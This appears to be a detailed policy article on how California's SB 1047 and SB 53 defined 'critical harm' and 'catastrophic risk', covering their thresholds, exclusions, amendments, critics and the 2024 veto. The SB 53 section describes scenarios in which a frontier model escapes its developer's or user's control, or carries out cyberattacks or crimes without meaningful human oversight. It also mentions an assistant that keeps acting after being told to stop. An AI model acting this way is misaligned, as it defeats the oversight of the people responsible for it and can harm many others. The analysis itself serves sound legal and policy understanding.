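# From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk" in California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

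## Critical harm in SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly passed it 48 to 15 in late August (CalMatters, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. Both bills had to define how bad an AI disaster must be before special rules apply. SB 1047 called such a disaster a "critical harm", and its best-known criteria were mass casualties and $500 million in damage.

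Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which in the spring of 2024 meant systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Because one such model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, legislators could not identify the risky ones by their intended use. They needed a measure that works before anyone has tested the model, so they chose the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust its internal numbers during training, which a developer can count. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

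The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, includes Wiener's argument for the threshold of 10^26 operations. Wiener wrote that average performance rises predictably with training compute and that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests on those models had found warning signs but no truly hazardous abilities, so he considered the next tenfold increase a prudent place to begin checking. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that size is a poor measure of risk, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. A later amendment added a cost threshold, and the final bill applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus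 some expensive modifications of them.

Besides defining which models it covered, SB 1047 had to define which harms, because a general-purpose model can play a part in almost any harm, from a bad recipe to a bank fraud. Existing negligence law already lets injured people sue over these, as Wiener told an Assembly committee on June 18, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). SB 1047 was meant to add specific duties that apply before anything has gone wrong, which negligence law mostly lacks. Nobody can test a model in advance for everything that might go wrong, so the definition of critical harm works as a list of what to test for. Lowering its threshold makes that list longer.

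### The definition in the final text

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has four limbs.

The weapons limb applies when somebody makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and mass casualties result. Financial damage alone is not enough, however large. A radiological device that killed nobody but closed a major port for ten years could have qualified only under the catch-all described below.

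The cyberattack part of the definition covers attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning physical or virtual systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. The attacks must result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must either conduct them or provide "precise instructions" for them, so a general lesson in hacking would not be enough. Either a single attack or a series can qualify, so ten related intrusions that each cause $50 million of damage could add up to a critical harm.

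The most intricate category, autonomous crime, covers harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. The model's conduct must be something that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human had done it. The bill uses this hypothetical because the law does not treat a model as having a mind with which to intend a crime. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence qualify, along with soliciting or abetting them. The conduct must also lead to death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and the total harm must again reach mass casualties or $500 million.

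The last category is a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to the rest. It has no numerical threshold of its own.

A harm on this list counts only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, "caused or materially enabled" it. "Caused" fits a model that acts by itself, while "materially enabled" fits a person who does the damage with the model's help. The bill does not define "materially enabled", though "materially" presumably rules out trivial help.

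Three exclusions then narrow the definition:

- Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's supporters circulated in August 2024, explains this as a limit to "marginal risks", meaning the risk a model adds beyond what earlier technology such as a search engine already made possible. A weapons recipe that anyone can google does not count against the model that repeats it.
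- Harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do the harm. If a criminal gang uses a chatbot to write the help menu for its hacking tool, the blackout that follows is not the chatbot's critical harm.
- Harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Supporters expected judges to apply the familiar "but-for" test here: would the attacker have managed it anyway, without what the developer did?

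Neither the final text of SB 1047 nor its April and June drafts define "mass casualties" or set a number for it. This matters most for the weapons limb, which has no dollar threshold as an alternative. A developer writing a test plan would have had to guess whether a nerve-agent attack that killed eight people and put forty in hospital qualified as critical harm, and even whether the forty counted, since "casualties" in ordinary usage includes the wounded. Eventually a court would have had to pick a number. The catch-all has the same problem, because "comparable severity" is hard to apply when one of the harms used for comparison has no fixed size. SB 53 later replaced the phrase with a count of people.

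SB 1047 does not define "damage" either. Broken equipment would surely have counted, but it is unclear whether a court would have included the lost sales of every business in a blacked-out city. The answer could determine whether a given blackout caused $500 million in damage.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 to draw comments, but reported receiving few. SB 1047 was introduced on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between that day and September 3. The early versions use a different term, "hazardous capability". The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this as a model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. "Critical harm" was already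 in that version, but only as a cross-reference to the same list.

The bill initially focused on what somebody could do with a model, including abilities that would surface only after outside experts had retrained it to bring them out. A developer who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability escaped most of the bill's duties, and could decide this before training began. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

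The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the June 18 hearing, explains why the bill's wording changed that month. The bill had alternated between two terms, one of which was defined only by reference to the other. Staff proposed that the bill refer throughout to the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm", and that it remove the exemption for models that a developer had declared harmless in advance. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing.

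Staff also disliked the "significantly more difficult" test. They gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's builder could have used a knife just as easily. Wiener and the sponsors said they had only wanted to exempt information that is easy to find elsewhere, so the committee narrowed the exemption to that. The committee called its wording imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI. The final text addresses this, at least in part, by requiring a source "other than a covered model".

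| | April 16 draft | June 18 committee text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million; the model conducts the attack or attacks, or gives precise instructions |
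| Crimes by a model | $500 million; any autonomous conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it | Mass casualties or $500 million; only serious or violent felonies | Mass casualties or $500 million; limited human oversight; only crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Catch-all | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity |
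| What falls outside | Harms not significantly harder to cause without a covered model | Harms from publicly accessible information | The three exclusions above |
| Inflation adjustment | None | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2026 |

The June committee text closed a gap in the cyberattack clause, which had covered only monetary damage. Before then, a cyberattack that killed thousands of people but caused little monetary damage did not clearly meet the clause's terms.

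The shift from capability to outcome was smaller than the change in vocabulary suggests. Under the April draft, a developer who could not rule out a hazardous capability could already rely on safeguards strong enough to prevent the harm. The final bill still required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, but it no longer let them settle the matter by certifying the model harmless at the start.

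### Where the $500 million came from

The $500,000,000 damage figure was in the bill from the start and stayed the same through every change to the surrounding wording. *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (Marks, 2024), a client alert that the law firm Benesch published eight days after the bill's introduction, already mentions that amount of damage through cyberattacks.

No reason for the $500 million figure appears to be on record. Wiener gave the Senate committee two paragraphs explaining the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but nothing comparable on why the figure was $500 million rather than $100 million or $5 billion. The staff analyses and the supporters' summary repeat the number without explaining it, and Wiener treated it as a settled part of the definition at the June hearing.

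The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, told the Senate committee in a letter that the threshold was "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing. A developer may be able to find out whether a model can help break into a power grid, but estimating the cost of the resulting blackout requires assumptions about the weather, the time of day and how fast the utility's engineers work. The institute wanted the figure removed, so that any model able to facilitate such attacks would be properly assessed, and it wanted property damage to count in the weapons part of the definition. Neither change made it into the final text. In June, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said nobody had directly complained to her about the definition of critical harm, including the $500 million threshold. That was probably true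 of her committee, but the institute had already objected to the threshold in the Senate.

An inflation clause would have raised the dollar amounts in the definition each year from January 1, 2026, in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The June committee text includes this clause, but the April 16 definition does not. The clause's purpose is unexplained, but it would have kept the threshold from shrinking in real terms.

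### What the term triggered

SB 1047 treated critical harm as a risk that developers had to anticipate. Before training a covered model, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the ability to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", how it would test for that risk, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The public would get a redacted copy, and the state Attorney General could demand the full one.

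Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill banned such use and release. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the June hearing that such testing took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions. That is a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

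SB 1047 also used the term "critical harm" to define other duties, which applied even if no such harm had occurred. Developers had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and send the Attorney General an annual statement on the critical harms their models might cause. They had 72 hours to report any safety incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

The penalty clause set a different and much lower threshold. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property harm, or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. One death was enough, and the clause set no minimum for property damage. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those maximums would be $10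 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders against the developer, and could seek an order even if no one had been hurt.

The June text already allowed remedies for harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, without any $500 million minimum, but short press descriptions made this easy to miss. Fortune (2024) wrote of a duty to avoid "severe harm" such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million, which a reader could easily take as the threshold for liability. Wiener encouraged the same reading at the June hearing, when he told legislators that the Attorney General could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had skipped the safety evaluation. He contrasted this with ordinary negligence law, which is not limited to harms over $500 million.

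Suppose a developer never writes a protocol and releases a model that helps someone disable a hospital's computers. One patient dies, and repairs cost $2 million. This falls far short of a critical harm, but the developer has breached its duties, and the penalty is available if the Attorney General can show that the breach caused the death. That might be hard to show because the missing precautions were aimed at much larger disasters, and no court ever had to rule on the question. If another developer's model contributes to a $600 million blackout despite good tests and sensible safeguards, and a court finds that the developer took reasonable care and met its other duties, there is no violation and therefore no penalty under the bill.

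## Objections to critical harm and Newsom's veto

Opponents of SB 1047 objected that no critical harm had ever happened, that developers cannot foresee what strangers will do with a model, that the definition was loosely worded, and that existing AI harms deserved attention first. They rarely disputed the $500 million figure. The best-known statement of their objections is a letter of August 15, 2024, in which eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. An Assembly committee amended and passed the bill the same day, so the text they were criticizing was already changing.

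### Harms that had not happened

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the eight, who called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Lofgren had already written to Wiener on August 7 that no standardized evaluations yet existed that would let a developer confidently confirm that a system could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups went further, telling Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties.

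Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill, answered the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. Its vice president, Gandhi, wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He pointed to AI systems that had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and to a study in which GPT-4 became a rudimentary web-hacking tool after some modification. Both examples are much less severe than mass casualties or a blackout causing $500 million in damage.

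But the case for the bill rested on the risks of future models, and the lack of past disasters is little evidence about those. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and the bill was aimed at larger models. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) likewise based their support on the risks of the next generation of models.

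Lofgren's point about testing was harder to answer. Gandhi replied that leading developers had already promised the White House they would run such tests, and that the federal standards agency, NIST, had released guidance in July. That guidance was still a draft. A developer could check whether a model gave useful advice about a pathogen, but had no agreed method for estimating casualties from the result.

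### What a developer can foresee

In a veto request of September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies (CalChamber, 2024) objected that a developer would have to make guarantees, years or decades ahead, about anyone who might fine-tune its model (train it further) on weapons data the developer had never used. They compared this to making an engine designer answer for every car that anyone might later build around the engine. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, written while the bill still used the term "hazardous capability", the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng had similarly argued that it was practically impossible for a developer to ensure that nobody would use its model to cause, say, $500 million in damage.

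In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, replied that developers only had to warrant that they expected nothing bad or do their best to reduce the danger. He also asked why the industry should get a free pass for half a billion dollars of damage when no other industry does. That is a good argument for having some threshold, but it does not explain the choice of $500 million, because it would work equally well at $100 million or $2 billion.

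The objection was strongest for open models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download and alter. A developer cannot recall those copies or monitor their use. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill would make creators responsible for "the whole chain of innovation". Lofgren predicted that companies would stop releasing open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development", partly because nobody would build on a model that its maker might have to shut down.

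The sponsors answered that the bill asked for reasonable care and that causation still mattered. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor, gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one. He argued that the original developer has not materially enabled the harm if the bad actor could have built the dangerous model from scratch just as easily. Responsibility would also pass to anyone who fine-tuned a model on a very large scale, at a cost above $10 million.

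The Chamber's example is therefore still partly valid. Fine-tuning a model on weapons data might cost a few thousand dollars, far too little to shift responsibility to the person who did it. The original developer could still have been held responsible for the result, but only if it had failed to take reasonable care, a much weaker requirement than a guarantee. The final text is also clumsy because its definition of a modified model, read literally, excludes copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The Attorney General might therefore have had to argue that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

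Some supporters accepted that the bill would discourage open releases. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on an earlier version, said it might substantially inhibit open-source development but thought the danger justified this. Lofgren and a fellow signatory, Anna Eshoo, told the Assembly's speaker that they doubted the bill would work, because a developer could publish a model in another state and Californians could still download it. They wanted governments to control the physical materials for weapons instead (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Gandhi had pointed out that the bill covered every company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. The bill would therefore have reached all the large American developers, but not a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

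### Loose wording

CalChamber objected in its letter that the definition of critical harm covered "automated phishing campaigns" as well as weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary phishing campaign would not have qualified, but the autonomous-crime category included loss of property, so it could have covered a model that acted with little human supervision and tricked people out of $500 million, for example by taking $1,000 from each of about 500,000 victims.

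Critics had better grounds for objecting to the catch-all for harms "of comparable severity." A lawyer could have argued that it covered any loss of about $500 million, whatever the cause. A court would have had reason to reject that reading, because it would make the specific categories for cyberattacks and autonomous crime nearly pointless, but the text did not settle the matter.

"Materially enabled", which the bill left undefined, was also open to dispute, although Calvin presented it as a restatement of ordinary injury law.

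Another dispute was over information that is already public. The final wording exempted only what an "ordinary person" could reasonably find, as *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out, although supporters often said that a model's repeating any public information did not count. The sponsors intended the narrower exemption. Calvin's overview gives the example of a model that pieces together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers. The harm counts because an ordinary person could not have done the synthesis, even though each paper is public.

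### Harms already happening

Lofgren's letter of August 7 listed misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs as demonstrable risks that the bill largely ignored. She and Eshoo later added scams. SB 1047 did largely ignore these risks, because its threshold was designed to exclude nearly all such harms. A fake pornographic image, for example, can ruin somebody's life but falls far short of mass casualties.

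Gandhi agreed that these harms needed laws and called for a "both/and" approach. The legislature was doing both. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists 17 bills on generative AI that Newsom signed in the month before the veto. One made it a crime to distribute sexually explicit deepfakes of a real person that cause serious distress, and another required tools for detecting AI-generated content. The objection would have been stronger if SB 1047 had displaced these bills, but there is little sign that it did.

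### What the August amendments changed

Wiener accepted several amendments that the AI developer Anthropic had suggested, as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported. The changes most relevant to the objections were these:

| Subject | Before August 15 | After |
|---|---|---|
| A model's part in the harm | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled", with a new exclusion for harms that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable |
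| Public information | Exempt if "publicly accessible" | Exempt if an ordinary person could reasonably get it |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False certifications | Penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| Civil penalties | Available for violations that had harmed nobody | Only for actual harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Taking over responsibility by fine-tuning | A computing threshold | The computing threshold and a cost above $10 million |

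Most of these changes favored developers, but narrowing the exemption for public information worked against them, because it meant that more harms counted. Wiener did not change "mass casualties", the $500 million threshold or "comparable severity".

The amendments won over few opponents. SC Media reported that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing". Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

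### Misreadings of the bill

Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) examined four common claims about the bill:

- Developers would have to prove their models safe. The bill had asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. CalChamber was still complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" in September, after the standard had become reasonable care.
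- Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted this claim, but perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false. An honest mistake about a model would not have been enough.
- The shutdown requirement would kill open models. Brookings was less sure that this one was a misreading. The June text limited the requirement to modified models "controlled by a developer" but did not clearly say the same of the original model. The August amendments added the missing words.
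- The bill would burden startups and academics. It applied only to developers who spent very large sums on computing.

None of these claims was about what counts as a critical harm. Brookings added that open releases might still create liability. It said a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous one.

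The Brookings article wrongly says that the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047 only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, when a single death could have been enough.

### The veto message

Newsom's (2024) first objection in his September 29 veto message to the state Senate was to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove equally or more dangerous. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted. CalChamber had made the same objection in its veto request, using the bill's own term to argue that critical harms from cheaper models would go "unchecked".

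Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where people use a system. He said it did not take into account whether a model worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model. The duties for a covered model were indeed the same whether it drafted restaurant menus or helped run a power station. But they mainly concerned critical harm, so they would not have required testing of ordinary work such as drafting menus.

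This is the closest Newsom comes in his veto message to objecting to the definition of critical harm. A law based on how a model is used would probably have covered a small model that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first. Its mistakes would usually hurt patients one at a time and never add up to a critical harm. Newsom may have wanted a law that covered a wider range of harms, but he did not say so.

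His third complaint was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably meaning evidence of how models' abilities were developing. He could easily have criticized the unexplained $500 million figure here, but he did not mention it. He also did not use the words "critical harm" or "mass casualties" in the message, and he used "threshold" only once, about computing and cost. He referred twice to "catastrophic harm" without questioning the idea.

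Newsom agreed with Wiener on the need to act early. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He was evidently willing to have state law address disasters of that scale, because on the same day he signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties.

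The veto message does not support the claim that Newsom vetoed the bill because of its definition of critical harm. His stated objections were to the choice of models and the evidence behind the bill, and a different damage figure would have addressed neither objection. The claim can't be ruled out entirely, though. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, that with a bill like this it depended on "who the last person on the call was", and a veto message is a politician's public explanation, which may omit some of his reasons.

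### Reactions and the expert group

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies and said they would now face no binding restrictions. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while legislators could still amend it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but the bill had received 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six too few for an override.

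Opponents welcomed the veto for different reasons. Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that Congress should write them. The investor Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism". None of them mentioned critical harm directly. CalChamber came closest when it asked that the next attempt use "clear and consistent definitions".

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about frontier models. They were Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. By December they were co-leading the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and had published *Update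 from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). Wiener had already promised to work with them on the next bill.

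## Catastrophic risk in SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, a little over three months after the veto. At first the bill only declared an intent to write safeguards for frontier models. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), legislators amended it seven times before the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on September 12 and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29. Unlike SB 1047, which would have banned some releases, SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle "catastrophic risk", so that term's definition determines what they have to disclose.

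### The enacted definition

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, contains the full enacted text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a sufficiently large harm. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things the law lists.

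A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is the possibility of a disaster rather than the disaster itself, which SB 1047 called a critical harm, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone is harmed. The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable and material". In negligence law, a harm is "foreseeable" if a reasonable person would have seen it coming, and "material" presumably rules out remote chances. But if a developer's own tests suggested a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills hundreds, its lawyers could not tell from the text whether that risk was material.

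The risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Because the list includes use, the definition covers a model that a company runs only on its own computers and never releases.

SB 53 uses "materially contribute" where SB 1047 used "caused or materially enabled". Contributing sounds like a lower standard than enabling, but how much lower is unclear because neither bill defines its verb. For example, a model that saved an experienced weapons chemist a month of work may have contributed to an attack without having made it possible.

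The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Legislative staff have repeatedly misstated the first threshold as "50 deaths", including in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for a September 11 hearing, and in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). A gas release that puts 51 people in intensive care and kills nobody meets the threshold. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries also count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. A developer could argue that the law requires at least 51 deaths or at least 51 serious injuries, but that argument would be hard to win because courts must construe the act liberally. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* came closer with "the death or injury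 of 50 or more people", but the injuries must be serious and there must be at least 51 victims.

The law does not define "serious injury" either. A separate clause on emergency reports uses "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury", without the word "physical", includes grave psychological harm.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so wiped databases, stolen trade secrets and money taken from bank accounts can all count toward the $1 billion. A loss in the value of equity does not count. Without that exclusion, a hack could have crossed the threshold merely because investors sold the victim's shares. The exclusion seems to cover only falls in value, so a thief who stole shares would still have caused a loss of property. As with SB 1047, it is unclear whether sales lost across a city during a blackout would count.

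All this harm has to arise from "a single incident", another phrase the bill does not define. An explosion is plainly one incident, but a computer worm that spreads through 4,000 companies over three weeks is harder to classify.

The model must also do one of these things:

- Give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A person can be in charge throughout. Property damage is enough here, which it was not in SB 1047, so a radiological device that killed nobody but contaminated more than $1 billion worth of port could now qualify.
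- Carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The cyberattack can hit any target, whereas SB 1047 covered only critical infrastructure. But the list of crimes is much shorter than SB 1047's. If a robot under a model's control burned down an empty $1.5 billion chip factory, the crime would be arson, which is not on the list.
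- Evade the control of its developer or user. No attack or crime is necessary, so the chip factory might count after all if the robot had slipped out of its operator's control. SB 1047 had no such category.

SB 53's list of harms has no catch-all for others "of comparable severity". The law firm Goodwin described the definition as aimed at catastrophe rather than at more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Zoe Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 ignored existing harms therefore applies to SB 53 too.

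*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the September 2 text, includes a letter in which the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition vague and overreaching. The letter objected to a "materially likely" standard, although those words are in neither the July draft's definition nor the enacted one. Its complaint about evading control was stronger, because the law has no technical criteria for it. An office assistant program that keeps sending emails after its user tells it to stop has arguably evaded control. That example falls below the harm threshold, but a developer still has to decide which evasions could plausibly lead to 51 casualties.

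### What the law excludes

The most important exclusion covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047's test was what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so its exclusion might not have covered a complete weapons recipe that a model repeated from an obscure journal, whereas SB 53's does. SB 53's exclusion does not cover a recipe that a model assembles from twenty papers if no public source contains anything similar. A developer also cannot cite somebody else's chatbot, even a small one, as the public source, which SB 1047's wording would have allowed.

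The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. This exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. Another exclusion covers harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the definition, which already requires a material contribution.

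California's Labor Code now contains a second version of the definition, which helps determine what employees can report with protection from retaliation. This version refers to foundation models, a wider class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore also be protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

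### From "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk"

*California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), the California Legislature's February 27 draft, used the term "critical risk". At that stage the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. It defined a critical risk as one that "will result in" death or serious injury for over 100 people, or in damage of over $1 billion to "rights in money or property". The harm could come from a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime by a model or a model's evasion of control. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 8 hearing, gives the same definition.

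Senator Scott Wiener changed "critical" to "catastrophic" on July 8, when he extended the bill to developers' safety practices. His press release from the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, still described protections for employees who reveal "critical risk". The July text also weakened "will result in" to "materially contribute to" and required the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It moved the four routes to harm into a separate definition of "dangerous capability". One such capability was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whether or not a person was in charge.

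Eight days later, the threshold fell from 100 people to 50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for a July 16 hearing, shows the new number in its marked-up text. That text also names murder and assault as crimes, defines property to include intangible property, and keeps the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct."

By September 5 that phrase was gone, and only the single incident remained. Assisting in a cyberattack no longer counted, and "limited human intervention" had become "no meaningful human oversight". In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the narrower definitions and new exclusions to an effort "to address opposition concerns", but did not list the removal of the phrase or of assisted cyberattacks among the changes. Staff kept their July explanation of why the bill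 covered cyberattacks, which begins with a model writing malware, although the new definition excludes attacks in which a person launches that malware and directs the attack.

The wording of the bill's preamble also became more cautious. The July version cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the enacted version refers to "concern" that it could.

### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

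Neither figure has a recorded explanation, and nobody is on record asking for either. The $1 billion threshold was in the February draft and never changed. It is twice SB 1047's $500 million threshold, which was also unexplained.

The drop from 100 to 50 is stranger, because the July committee analysis explains so many other changes. Staff spent several pages justifying amendments on revenue thresholds, audits, penalties and reporting deadlines, but did not discuss the casualty count. By default, that leaves it among the "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" mentioned at the end, although halving the threshold is a substantive change. A lower count brings more risks under the law, so industry probably did not request it, but that is a guess.

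Accounts of the later bargaining do not explain the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes negotiations with industry in the final weeks over who would qualify as a whistleblower and what they could report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote to the committee in September about developer size, trade secrets, penalties and deadlines. The passages that committee staff reproduced contain no objection to either threshold.

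In their July analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a high threshold limits the law to "only the most dire situations". This reason would justify a threshold of 500 people as easily as one of 50, and staff wrote it about the 100-person version. Their September analysis does not include the sentence.

The figures are also harder to update than SB 1047's would have been. SB 53 has no inflation clause, so the $1 billion threshold will shrink in real terms. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but its mandate does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

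### Marginal risk and the California Report

Newsom's working group published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025, and Wiener presented the expanded SB 53 as building on it. But the bill had included the $1 billion threshold, the original 100-person threshold and the routes to harm almost four months earlier, so these cannot have come from the report.

The committee took from the report its advice to focus on marginal risk, which supporters had already used to explain SB 1047's exclusion for public information. Staff argued that every capability on the bill's list had previously required expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could synthesize that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen.

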